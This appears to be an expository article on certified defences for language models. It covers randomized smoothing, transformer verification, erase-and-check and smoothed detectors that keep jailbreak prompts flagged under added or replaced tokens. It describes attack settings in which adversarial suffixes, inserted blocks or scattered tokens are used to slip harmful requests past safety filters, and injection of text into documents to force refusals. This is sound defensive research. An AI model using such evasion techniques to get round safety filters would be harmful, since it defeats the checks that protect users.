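# Certified guarantees for language model outputs, from class labels to safety properties

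## What a classifier certificate proves and what a language model needs

A certified defence is a way of running a machine-learning system that comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can change the system's behaviour. The idea grew out of work on image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can often make such a network give the wrong label by changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences that seemed to resist the attacks of the day, but most later failed against stronger ones, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter recounted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A proof covers every attack within the stated limit, including stronger ones developed later.

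The proof for one input is called a certificate. It covers a defined set of altered inputs, called the perturbation set. If that set contains every input within some distance of the original, the certified radius is the largest distance for which the proof holds. Some certificates hold with certainty, while others hold with a stated statistical confidence, such as 99.9%.

Large language models fit this scheme badly. A language model responds to a text prompt one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The response may be hundreds of tokens long, and two runs on the same prompt may produce different responses. People who deploy a model usually need the response to have some property, such as being harmless or containing no private data, rather than one particular wording. So they have to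 decide what to prove before they can prove anything. The classifier certificate is the natural place to start because later attempts keep reusing its parts.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a second classifier g from any classifier f, called the base model. To label an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel, runs f on the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and returns the label that f gives most often. In symbols, g(x) is the label c that maximizes the probability that f(x + ε) = c, where ε is the Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

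A tiny nudge to x can flip f's answer at that single point. The answer of g depends on f's answers over a whole cloud of points, and the cloud around x overlaps heavily with the cloud around a nearby x′. Cohen and colleagues turned this intuition into an exact radius. Let p be the probability that f returns the winning label on a noisy copy of x. Then, with two labels, g returns the same label for every x′ whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

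R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5.

The proof considers the worst case. Let x′ be an altered input at distance d from x, and assume only that f gives the winning label on a share p of the cloud around x. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, the classifier that fits this description and makes the label rarest in the cloud around x′ has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the line from x to x′. For that classifier, the label's share of the cloud around x′ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above one half exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Because f could be this classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. The proof uses nothing about the inner workings of f, so the base model can be of any size.

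No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on sampling. The procedure runs f on n noisy copies of the input, counts the k copies that receive the label, and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p. This bound is the value of p at which k or more copies would receive the label with probability exactly α. The bound exceeds the true p in at most a fraction α of such experiments. If all n copies receive the label, the condition reduces to pⁿ = α, so the bound is α^(1/n).

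Suppose 100 noisy copies all receive the same label and the required confidence is 99.9%, so that α = 0.001. Then p is at least 0.001^(1/100), or 0.933. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.50, about 0.75. If one copy received a different label, the bound would fall to about 0.911 and the radius to about 0.67. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

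Certifying a larger radius takes more copies. Even if f returned the same label everywhere, certifying a radius of 4σ at this confidence would take about 100,000 copies. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, certification with that many copies took 110 seconds per image. The best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave a correct and certified label on 49% of the test images, and a correct label on 67% of them without an attack.

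The certificate covers g, the wrapped system with its noise and vote, so an image sent directly to f has no protection. The procedure also abstains when the lower bound on p does not exceed one half, and an attacker can exploit this. Altering an image within the certified radius cannot change the label of g, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that a system estimating the vote from samples abstains.

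### Bound propagation

The older way to certify a classifier is to analyse the base network directly, which requires no noise, vote or confidence level. A verifier starts with an interval for each input value, computes the range of values each neuron in the first layer could take, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, the property holds for the whole perturbation set.

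Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a two-variable example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, let one layer compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and let the next layer add the two results. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds each intermediate result between −2 and 2, but ignores that both depend on the same variables, so it bounds the sum between −4 and 4. Over many layers the excess compounds until the bounds are useless. A tighter method called CROWN carries linear expressions in the original inputs through the network and gives exact bounds for this example. It still has to approximate every nonlinear step, so it may return "unknown" even when the property holds. Splitting the problem into cases can resolve these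 unknowns, but it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models, are hard to analyze this way. Their attention layers let each position in a text draw on every other position, with weights that the network computes from the text itself. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which introduced the first verification algorithm for them, explained that attention is difficult because it multiplies and divides quantities that all vary with the perturbation, and because each position's output depends on all positions at once. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, still describe the field as "at a very early stage". They test their improved bounds on small sentiment classifiers and on TinyBERT, a compressed text encoder. Longer inputs are also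 harder to certify. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, find an exact solution for one step of the attention calculation that earlier verifiers approximated. In their synthetic test, the share of cases they could certify still fell from 18% with 4 tokens to under 1% with 16, and to zero with 32.

The networks in the field's annual verification contest are much smaller than the language models in everyday use, which have billions of parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the contest, where the largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformer benchmark has two networks that classify small images, one with two layers and one with three. Neither has more than 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed the benchmark shrank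 them on account of how hard transformers are to verify. Two other benchmarks also include networks with transformer layers, some possibly larger, but those networks take only four or five numbers as input. The sentence-classification benchmark uses a network of about 4,000 parameters, whose input is 30 numbers that a separate, unverified language model has computed from the sentence. Memory is one of several obstacles to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any of its own matrices.

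Greater scale alone would not close the gap. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues point out in *BEAVER* (2025) that existing verifiers handle networks that map each input to one fixed output, whereas a language model samples each token and feeds it back in as input.

### The statement to prove

What, then, would one want to prove about a language model M and a prompt x? A reasonable candidate is this:

for every x′ in the perturbation set of x, the probability that a response y drawn from M on x′ satisfies the predicate is at least 1 − δ.

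The predicate is a yes-or-no test on the response, or on the prompt and response together, and δ is the failure rate the person asking will tolerate. The corresponding statement for a smoothed image classifier is much shorter: for every x′ within distance R, g(x′) = g(x). Each part of the longer statement depends on an unstated choice.

**The input set.** Pixel values vary continuously, but text is made of tokens from a discrete vocabulary. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for such inputs. Perturbation sets for text are therefore usually defined by the number of edits. These sets are finite but too large to check one variant at a time. For example, a 20-token prompt with up to five tokens replaced, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 5 × 10²⁷ variants.

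*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapts smoothing from images to text by using random word deletion as the noise. It deletes each word of the input with a probability of, say, 90%, runs the base classifier on what is left, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a vote. If an attacker substitutes r words, all r of them are deleted with probability 0.9^r, and what remains of the altered text then matches what remains of the original. No label's share of the vote can therefore move by more than 1 − 0.9^r. Six substitutions can move it by at most 0.47, too little to overturn a unanimous vote, while seven could move it by 0.52. The largest radius the method can certify at this deletion rate is therefore six words, and the full theorem extends the same radius to insertions and deletions. Median certified radii in the experiments ranged from two words, on short news items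 and on film reviews, to eight words, on articles that averaged 385 words.

These guarantees are real, but they cover a small range of inputs compared with what a chatbot faces, since a user may type anything. They also cover some edits that should change the answer. Inserting "not" into a film review is a single edit, and a sentiment classifier that ignored it would count as robust even though its label was wrong.

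People disagree about what "harmless" means, so a proof needs a concrete test, called the judge, to decide whether a response passes. Wadhwa and colleagues allow any deterministic test of the finished response, such as a string match, a program that scans code for security flaws, a trained toxicity classifier, or a second language model that always gives the same verdict on the same text. They state explicitly that their guarantees are relative to the test. If the judge passes a response that a careful reader would call dangerous, the certificate is still mathematically true. If the judge has a known error rate, the bound needs to be corrected for it. A test that reads only the response also can't check properties that depend on the question, such as whether an answer is on topic.

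A language model assigns each response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. The sampling probability is the sum of these probabilities over all responses that satisfy the predicate, and it depends on the sampling settings. Wadhwa and colleagues use the model's raw distribution, so their figure no longer applies if an operator changes the sampling temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens appear.

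The tolerance δ is different from the α of the previous pages. The α of a smoothing certificate is the chance that the certifier drew a misleading sample and issued a false certificate. The δ in the target statement is a failure rate of the system that remains even when the certificate is correct. With δ = 0.001, a service that answers a million covered prompts may produce a thousand violations, and an attacker who can repeat a prompt gets many chances to produce one.

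**Base model or wrapped system.** Finally, M may stand for the model's weights alone, or for the model together with noise, voting, a filter or a rule for declining to answer. A company that serves a model from its own computers controls the whole wrapped system, so a guarantee about that system covers what its customers receive. If a developer has published the weights, anyone can download them and discard the filter, as Wadhwa and colleagues observe, so only a guarantee about the weights is useful.

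### Why a response cannot serve as a class

Reusing smoothing by treating each possible response as a label and taking the vote as before is "essentially useless", according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The number of classes equals the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length, which is about 10⁴⁷⁰ for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a response of 100 tokens.

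The standard smoothing procedure needs one class to win more than half of the noisy copies, and a language model's votes are scattered over many different responses. The number of possible responses is not a problem by itself, since a smoothed classifier never has to list its classes. Suppose a model picks the same token 99% of the time at each of 100 positions. The chance that it produces the most common response in full is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the procedure abstains, even if every response is harmless and they all give the same advice.

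Seferis and colleagues therefore put a judge between the model and the vote. Their systems take an image and a text prompt. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, leaves the prompt unchanged, and has the judge label each response harmful or harmless. With two classes, the old theorem applies again and gives a certified radius. However, they acknowledge that the wrapped system no longer returns what the original model returns. In its simplest form, it returns only the judge's verdict instead of an answer.

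A classifier certificate also guarantees less than a language model user needs. In the example with 100 copies, suppose a perfect judge has passed all 100 responses. At any distance under 0.75, the certificate guarantees that passing responses outnumber failing ones, but a user who receives one response drawn at random needs more than a bare majority to pass. By the formula from the proof, the share of passing responses at distance d is at least Φ(1.50 − d/0.5). To guarantee a share of 90% or more, d must stay below about 0.11, a seventh of the original radius. The 100 copies can't guarantee 99% at any distance, because even when all of them pass, they establish only 93.3% for the unaltered input. Establishing 99% for that input would take 688 copies, all of them passing.

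### How one changed token alters the rest

Certifying a response token by token also avoids the explosion of classes, but the result is unsound. Classifier methods can handle the next token because it is one label from a list of 50,000. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain the flaw in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They study an attacker who tampers with the training data, and propose a voting method called Targeted Partition Aggregation as a defense, but the flaw is the same when the attacker alters the prompt.

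A certificate for the tenth token shows that no permitted alteration changes that token if the first nine stay the same. Suppose a model answers a question about cleaning a kitchen counter with a sentence that begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water, and a verifier has certified every token except the first. If an attacker's alteration changes "You" to "To", the model generates the rest from a different beginning. Every later distribution is then different, and the sentence may end by recommending bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. The certificate for "water" doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the earlier tokens are unchanged.

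Token certificates combine to guarantee a response up to the first position that lacks one. If the first token cannot change, the second token's certificate has the prefix it assumed, and the same reasoning applies to each later certified token until that position. Bounding the shift in each next-token distribution for every possible prefix is also sound, but the resulting guarantee weakens as the response gets longer. If an altered prompt can shift each distribution by at most 1%, the guaranteed chance that two 300-token responses coincide is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bound therefore allows the probability of a harmful response to change by as much as 95 percentage points.

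### Stability and validity

Even a sound and complete chain of token certificates would prove only that a chatbot's output does not change, and few users want that guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability and distinguish it from validity, which allows the output to change as long as it does not become one of a defined set of harmful outputs. For a classifier with a handful of labels, the two properties largely coincide, since any change of label is an error. The cleaning advice shows how they differ in text.

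| Response to the original prompt | Response to the altered prompt | Stable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the counter with bleach and water. | Clean the counter with bleach and water. | Yes | Yes |
| Clean the counter with bleach and water. | Wipe the surface down with diluted bleach. | No | Yes |
| Clean the counter with bleach and water. | Clean the counter with bleach and ammonia. | No | No |
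| Clean the counter with bleach and ammonia. | Clean the counter with bleach and ammonia. | Yes | No |

The harmless rewording in the second row changes almost every word, while the dangerous answer in the third changes only one. A certificate that limits how many words of the response may differ would therefore accept the dangerous answer and reject the rewording. As the last row shows, stability offers no protection when the original response was already harmful, because it only compares the altered response with the original. Validity instead applies the target statement's predicate directly to the altered response.

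Stability is still useful in some cases. Ghitu and Wicker also discuss a laboratory instruction that changes from 2.3 grams of one copper compound to 2.2 grams of another. Neither version looks harmful, nobody could list all the wrong quantities in advance, and the person doing the experiment needs exactly the original. For most conversation, though, validity is the property to aim for, and the target statement above is a statement of validity.

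Validity has its own weakness, because a system can satisfy it by not answering. A system that refused every request would never recommend ammonia, and it would satisfy any predicate of the form "contains no dangerous instruction" with probability 1. The same applies when a wrapped system abstains because its vote is close. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies per prediction and 1% of the time with 10,000.

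## Erase-and-check and smoothed detectors certify the prompt's label

A language model has a vast number of possible responses, but a detector can sort prompts into just two classes, harmful and harmless. Such a detector is an ordinary classifier, so the methods of the previous pages apply to it. An operator can put it in front of any language model and refuse every prompt it flags. These certificates guarantee that a harmful prompt stays flagged when somebody adds or changes a limited number of tokens, which is a narrower guarantee than the target one about responses.

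### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

The simplest of these certificates requires no noise or voting. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts from a safety filter, which can be any program that reads a text and returns "harmful" or "harmless". Such a filter may flag a request but miss the same request with extra words attached. The paper's procedure, erase-and-check, removes possible additions by brute force and runs the filter on each text that remains.

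In the suffix setting, the extra tokens all come at the end. The procedure runs the filter on the prompt as received, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a maximum erase length d, which the operator chooses. If the filter flags any of these texts, the procedure flags the prompt. Suppose the filter flags "Tell me how to rob a bank" but misses the same sentence followed by the stray words "lantern seven softly". If each word is one token, the third erasure restores the original sentence, and the filter flags it.

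In the insertion setting, the extra tokens form one unbroken block anywhere in the prompt, so the procedure erases each unbroken block of up to d tokens in turn. In the infusion setting, up to d extra tokens can be scattered anywhere in the prompt, so the procedure has to erase each subset of up to d tokens in turn.

The proof is the same in all three settings. Let P be a harmful prompt, and let P′ be P with at most d added tokens, placed as the setting allows. One of the erasures removes exactly the added tokens and leaves P. The procedure therefore runs the filter on P itself, and one "harmful" verdict is enough to flag P′. So

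Pr[erase-and-check flags P′] ≥ Pr[the filter flags P].

The probabilities matter only if the filter is random. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text and it flags P, then erase-and-check is certain to flag every P′ in the perturbation set. The inequality also holds on average over a collection of prompts, so measuring the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter flags gives the share that erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag under any attack of this kind.

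Kumar and colleagues did this with two filters, using AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests. The first was Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It flagged 92% of the requests, averaged over 60,000 runs because its answers vary. The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller text classifier, which they trained on 400 of the requests. It flagged all of the other 120. The certified rates for all three settings are therefore 92% and 100%, whatever the value of d, but they apply only to the tested requests. For new requests from the same source, the formula used earlier for smoothing gives DistilBERT a lower bound of only 94.4% at 99.9% confidence.

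A filter that flagged every text would have a certified rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the share of harmless prompts that the filter passes. With d = 20 in the suffix setting, erase-and-check passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. These pass rates were measured on one set of prompts and are not certified.

### The cost of checking every erasure

The number of texts to check grows slowly in the suffix setting and very quickly in the infusion setting. The counts for a received prompt of 50 tokens are as follows.

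| Where the extra tokens may be | Most tokens erased | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Scattered | 3 | 20,876 |
| Scattered | 6 | 18,260,636 |

The third count, 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600, is the number of ways to erase none, one, two or three tokens out of 50. Allowing several separate blocks also makes the count large. With k blocks of up to d tokens each in a prompt of n tokens, it grows roughly as (nd)ᵏ.

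In the experiments, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover an inserted block of up to 30 tokens. Covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds, even though the test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens and so produced about 6,500 texts each. With Llama 2 as the filter, the tests covered at most a 12-token block or three scattered tokens.

More checks also mean more false alarms, because a single wrong verdict flags the whole prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, it would flag about 2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks, 56% after 811, and practically all of them after 20,876. Real errors are not independent, since the texts overlap heavily, but the results show the same tendency. Llama 2's pass rate fell faster in the insertion setting than in the suffix setting.

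Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem for DistilBERT by adding shortened versions of harmless prompts, labelled harmless, to its training data. It then passed 98.3% of harmless prompts with blocks of up to 30 tokens and 99.2% with six scattered tokens. They did not add shortened versions of harmful prompts, because part of a harmful request may be harmless. For Llama 2, they addressed the same problem by instructing it to answer "not harmful" when a request is too short or incomplete.

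An operator can save time by checking a random sample of the erasures, but the proof then covers only the runs in which the sample includes the erasure that recovers the original prompt. In the suffix setting, checking 30% of the erasures still caught more than 90% of the altered prompts that Kumar and colleagues generated with one known attack.

### Why the guarantee runs in one direction

The certificate covers harmful prompts altered to look harmless, but not harmless prompts altered to get flagged, because a single "harmful" verdict on any text the procedure checks is enough to flag the prompt. An altered harmful prompt is flagged as long as the verdict on the original, which is one of those texts, is correct. An altered harmless prompt passes only if the verdict on every text is correct, and most of those texts contain some of the attacker's tokens. An attacker can get a harmless question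 flagged by appending a short harmful request.

Kumar and colleagues consider this acceptable because a user has no reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful. That is persuasive when one person writes the whole prompt, but many prompts now include e-mails, web pages or documents by other people. An outsider could plant a sentence in one of them so that the system refuses to process it. This denial of service is usually less harmful than a dangerous answer, but the certificate does not prevent it.

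In exchange, the one-sided rule gives much larger radii than a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues compare the two in the suffix setting, where the vote checks the same texts but flags the prompt only if most of them look harmful. The vote cannot certify a suffix longer than d/2, because most of the texts would still contain part of the suffix and the filter may pass all of those. A certified suffix must also be shorter than the number of texts that the filter flags for the unaltered prompt, which can be small because a request often stops looking harmful once it loses its last few words.

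Erase-and-check covers only added tokens. If someone replaces "rob" with a synonym or rephrases the whole sentence, no erasure restores the original, so the theorem doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the request itself as future work. Smoothed detectors cover replaced tokens, but with smaller radii.

### Voting over fragments of the prompt

A smoothed detector applies randomized smoothing to a base detector that classifies prompts. One common form of noise is ablation, which keeps a random selection of tokens in each copy of the prompt and hides the rest. The reasoning resembles that behind the word-deletion certificate described earlier, except that every copy keeps the same number of tokens.

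Take a prompt of 100 tokens, and let each copy keep 10 of them. Suppose an attacker replaces five tokens. A copy that happens to hide all five is identical to the copy made from the original prompt with the same selection, so the base detector gives it the same verdict. The first changed token is hidden with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99 given that the first is hidden, and so on:

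(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.584.

The remaining 41.6% of copies contain at least one changed token, and in the worst case the attacker controls the verdict on all of them. If the base detector flags 95% of the copies of the original prompt, it must still flag at least 95% − 41.6% = 53.4% of the copies of the altered one, which is a majority. With six changed tokens, the chance of hiding all of them falls to 0.522. The guaranteed share is then 47.2%, which is less than a majority, so the certified radius is five tokens.

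A majority vote can certify the label against one changed token only if each copy keeps fewer than half of the prompt's tokens. If each copy keeps 70 of the 100 tokens, a changed token appears in 70% of the copies. Those copies' votes could all flip, leaving a label that had won unanimously with only 30% of the vote.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024) found this trade-off in *CR-UTP* when they applied random masking to text classifiers. A copy is safe from an attacker's trigger words only if it hides all of them. If each word is hidden with the same probability, that probability must exceed 0.5 for a one-word trigger and 0.707 for a two-word trigger for more than half of the copies to hide the whole trigger. Raising the share of hidden words from 30% to 80% lowered accuracy by about 35%, so they searched for instructions that help the model classify heavily masked text.

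*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition, that the winning label's share must stay above one half after subtracting the largest possible shift, and adds steps to reduce computation. In one step, a language model ranks the input's words by importance and keeps only a fixed number. The certified radius counts changes to this shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, where changing one word may alter the ranking and so replace several of the words that were kept. A radius of three in the shortened text therefore does not imply a radius of three in the prompt the user typed.

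### A published radius that its proof does not support

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* reports the largest radii for this kind of smoothing. Its system always keeps the operator's instructions and the formatting around the user's message, but prevents the model from attending to a random part of the message. It runs the model many times this way and takes the majority outcome, either refusal or compliance. Language models handle text with missing words badly, so the system first fine-tunes the model on safety prompts with random gaps. The reported average certified radius against one attack is 14.6 tokens when 70% of the tokens are kept and 18.4 when 50% are kept.

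By the reasoning above, both settings should certify nothing. The discrepancy arises because the theorem mistakenly states a weaker condition than its proof derives. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides every changed token, and let the margin be the winning label's share minus the other label's share. The proof correctly shows that the vote is stable if the margin exceeds 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem and the algorithm that computes the radii require only that it exceed 1 − 2ρ. With two labels, the proved condition ensures that the winning share stays above one half after the tokens are changed, while the weaker condition ensures only that it stays above zero.

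A counterexample shows that the theorem as stated is false. Suppose a model refuses every fragment of a harmful prompt except those containing one particular token. The original prompt lacks that token, so the vote for refusal is unanimous and the margin is 1. With 70% of the tokens kept, ρ for a single changed token is 0.3, and the theorem requires a margin above 0.4, so it certifies the prompt against one change. But if an attacker replaces one of the prompt's tokens with the special token, it appears in 70% of the fragments, and the system complies.

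The next table compares the reported median radii with the largest radius that the proved condition allows, even for a unanimous vote. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens kept | Largest radius the proof allows | Reported median radius | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
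| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

Even the weaker condition cannot produce averages as high as 14.6 and 18.4. With the reported 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote establishes a share of at least 99.993%. The weaker condition would allow at most seven changes when 70% of the tokens are kept and 13 when 50% are kept.

The error does not affect the measured results. The defended system gave harmful answers to 1.2% of one attack's prompts, compared with 84.2% for the undefended model, which is still evidence that it resists this attack. The lemma about ρ is also correct and gives the 0.584 in the example. But it applies only to replaced tokens, although the paper's description of the attacker also mentions insertions and deletions. An inserted token lengthens the prompt and shifts every later token, so the copies no longer match one to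 one.

### Certification as a knapsack problem

The ablation calculation counts every copy that contains a changed token as controlled by the attacker. This may be too pessimistic for other kinds of noise. For example, if the noise replaces tokens with random words instead of hiding them, any text that can arise from the altered prompt can also arise from the original, though perhaps far less often. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to calculate the exact worst case.

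Let x be the original prompt, x′ the altered one, and z a noisy text that either could produce. Let p be the share of noisy copies of x that the detector flags. The worst possible detector with this p flags as few noisy copies of x′ as possible. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items of given weight and value under a limit on total weight. Each text z is an item whose weight is the probability that x produces it and whose value is the probability that x′ produces it. The chosen items are the texts the detector flags, and they must have a total weight of exactly p and the smallest possible total value.

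The solution is to sort the texts by the ratio of value to weight and take them in increasing order until their total weight reaches p, splitting the last text if necessary. Their total value is a lower bound on the share of copies of x′ that the detector flags. No larger bound can be proved from p alone. This is another form of the Neyman–Pearson argument used in the proof for Gaussian noise, and Chen and colleagues recover the Gaussian formula from it.

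For text there are far too many items to list, but they fall into groups with equal ratios. If the noise hides each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens, there are two groups. Texts in which all d changed positions are hidden have a total weight of βᵈ, and x′ produces them exactly as often as x does. All the other texts that x can produce show at least one original token that the attacker has replaced, so x′ never produces them. The worst-case detector fills its quota from the second group first, which leaves

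guaranteed share = p − (1 − βᵈ),

or zero if this is negative. With random replacement words instead of a mask, there are more groups. The resulting certificate is at least as strong for the same p, for any noise level below the extreme, and it approaches the masking certificate as the vocabulary grows. At a vocabulary of about 50,000, the two nearly always give the same radius.

The formula shows why these radii stay small. Chen and colleagues use a β of 0.1 or 0.25 so that the detector can still read most of the prompt. With β = 0.25, two changed tokens and p = 0.95, the guaranteed share is 0.95 − 0.9375 = 0.0125, which is too low for a majority vote to certify anything.

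They obtain useful radii by lowering the threshold. Their detector flags a prompt if the share of flagged copies exceeds τ = 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. This value comes from tests on harmless prompts. When none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt is flagged, the true share is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. Because so few flagged copies are enough to flag the prompt, the method comes close to erase-and-check, where one flagged text is enough.

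On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens when the noise replaced words with random ones. The average was 1.54 with Llama-3-8B, a smaller open model. A second model tried to reconstruct the noisy text before the detector classified it, because detectors perform poorly on corrupted prompts.

For attacks that add a suffix, the average radius with Llama-3-8B was 6.41. The procedure leaves the first ten tokens of the prompt untouched, appends 20 copies of a padding string, and applies noise to everything after the tenth token. The radius counts replacements within that region, so a radius of 6.41 does not mean that the attacker may append six tokens. Because the method doesn't cover insertions or deletions, Chen and colleagues do not compare these radii with those of erase-and-check.

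The threshold largely determines the results. Over six combinations of detector and noise, raising τ from 0.000046 to 0.001 reduced the average radius from about 1.6 to about 1.1. At τ = 0.1 it was zero. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the corresponding formula for Gaussian noise:

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

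Setting τ = 0.5 gives the earlier formula. In the example with 100 unanimous copies, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.01 would raise the radius from 0.75 to 1.91 without any change in the detector.

A low threshold is reasonable for an alarm, since missing a harmful prompt may be much worse than checking a harmless one, but applying it can require many noisy copies of each prompt. At the edge of the certified radius, the proof may guarantee only that the probability of flagging a noisy copy is slightly above τ. An operator who ran 1,000 copies of such a prompt would then see none flagged about 95% of the time, and would need about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of seeing one flagged. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per prompt for certification, and their full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight high-end processors. With 10,000 copies per prompt, the average radius would have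 been about 1.4 instead of 1.6.

Delattre and colleagues extend the knapsack calculation to detectors that read an image and a text together. They address cases where the picture and caption are harmless separately but harmful together, as in some hateful memes. Separate certificates for changed tokens and changed pixels do not add up to a joint one. An attacker can stay within both limits and still change the verdict, because the worst-case detector weighs the two kinds of evidence together. Delattre and colleagues therefore sort the noisy text-image pairs by a single combined ratio. For a given number of changed tokens, their theorem gives the largest image change that leaves the prompt flagged.

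### When added words change the right label

All these certificates assume that the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. This is nearly always true for small changes to an image's pixels, but often false for changes to words, as the film review with an inserted "not" showed. If the filter flags "Tell me how to rob a bank", as before, then by the theorem erase-and-check also flags two harmless prompts, as long as d is large enough to cover the extra words. In the suffix setting, it flags "Tell me how to rob a bank in this video game", which adds a four-word suffix. In the insertion setting, it flags "Tell me how to report someone who plans to rob a bank", which inserts a block of five words. A better filter can't fix this, because both errors follow from correctly flagging the original sentence.

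The pass rates of 97% and 98% are weak evidence about such cases. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the harmless test prompts, and their published examples cover topics such as Marie Curie and Halloween traditions. Erasing words from a question about Halloween seldom leaves a harmful request. Questions from a fraud investigator, a novelist or a worried parent would be a harder test, because they often contain a fragment that is a harmful request on its own.

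Chen and colleagues raise the same objection, noting that a reader may reasonably consider a harmful request harmless if it is followed by "Do not answer this". They conclude that certified radii against suffixes should not be too large. Their own method has this problem as β approaches 1. The noise destroys everything after the first ten tokens, and the certified radius against suffixes becomes infinite, but the detector's output no longer depends on what the rest of the prompt means.

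They also estimate how large a radius should be. For each harmful request, they count K, the fewest tokens whose removal would leave nothing harmful. A judge who understood the request perfectly would change the verdict after K well-chosen edits, so the verdict can be stable for at most K − 1 edits. For "Tell me how to rob a bank", replacing "rob" with "find" is enough, so K is 1 and the correct radius is zero. Over their 50 requests, K − 1 averaged 2.12, based on their own annotations, which no second group checked.

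Given this estimate, an average certified radius of 2.02 is already close to the largest desirable value. The average rose to 2.76 in a variant where GPT-4o reconstructed the hidden words before the detector classified the text. GPT-4o could infer a harmful request from the context even when the words that made it harmful were gone. If the annotations are right, some of this variant's certificates cover prompts that are no longer harmful and guarantee that the system still flags them.

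So a larger radius is not always better, whatever the threshold or type of noise. A certificate based on meaning would need a perturbation set containing only prompts with the same correct label as the original, and nobody knows how to define that set exactly.

### From the prompt's label to the response

The target statement was about responses drawn from a model M. The theorems about detectors do not involve M, so they would still hold if the operator replaced it with another model.

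When the filter flags a prompt, the wrapped system can return a fixed refusal, so a guarantee that the prompt stays flagged is also a guarantee about the response. With a deterministic filter, this guarantee meets the target statement with δ = 0 for every harmful prompt that the filter recognizes and every permitted addition to it. When a prompt passes the filter, there is no guarantee about the response. The filter may have missed a harmful request, as Llama 2 did with 8% of the AdvBench requests, or the model may give dangerous advice in answer to an innocent question, as in the cleaning example.

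Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under certain assumptions, no general method can close this gap by producing a filter that flags exactly those prompts to which the model would respond harmfully. Their setting has an untrusted language model, a source of many varied innocent prompts, and a filter that must let nearly all of those prompts through. The filter's designers may query the model during development, but the filter lacks full access to the model's weights and runs significantly faster than the model.

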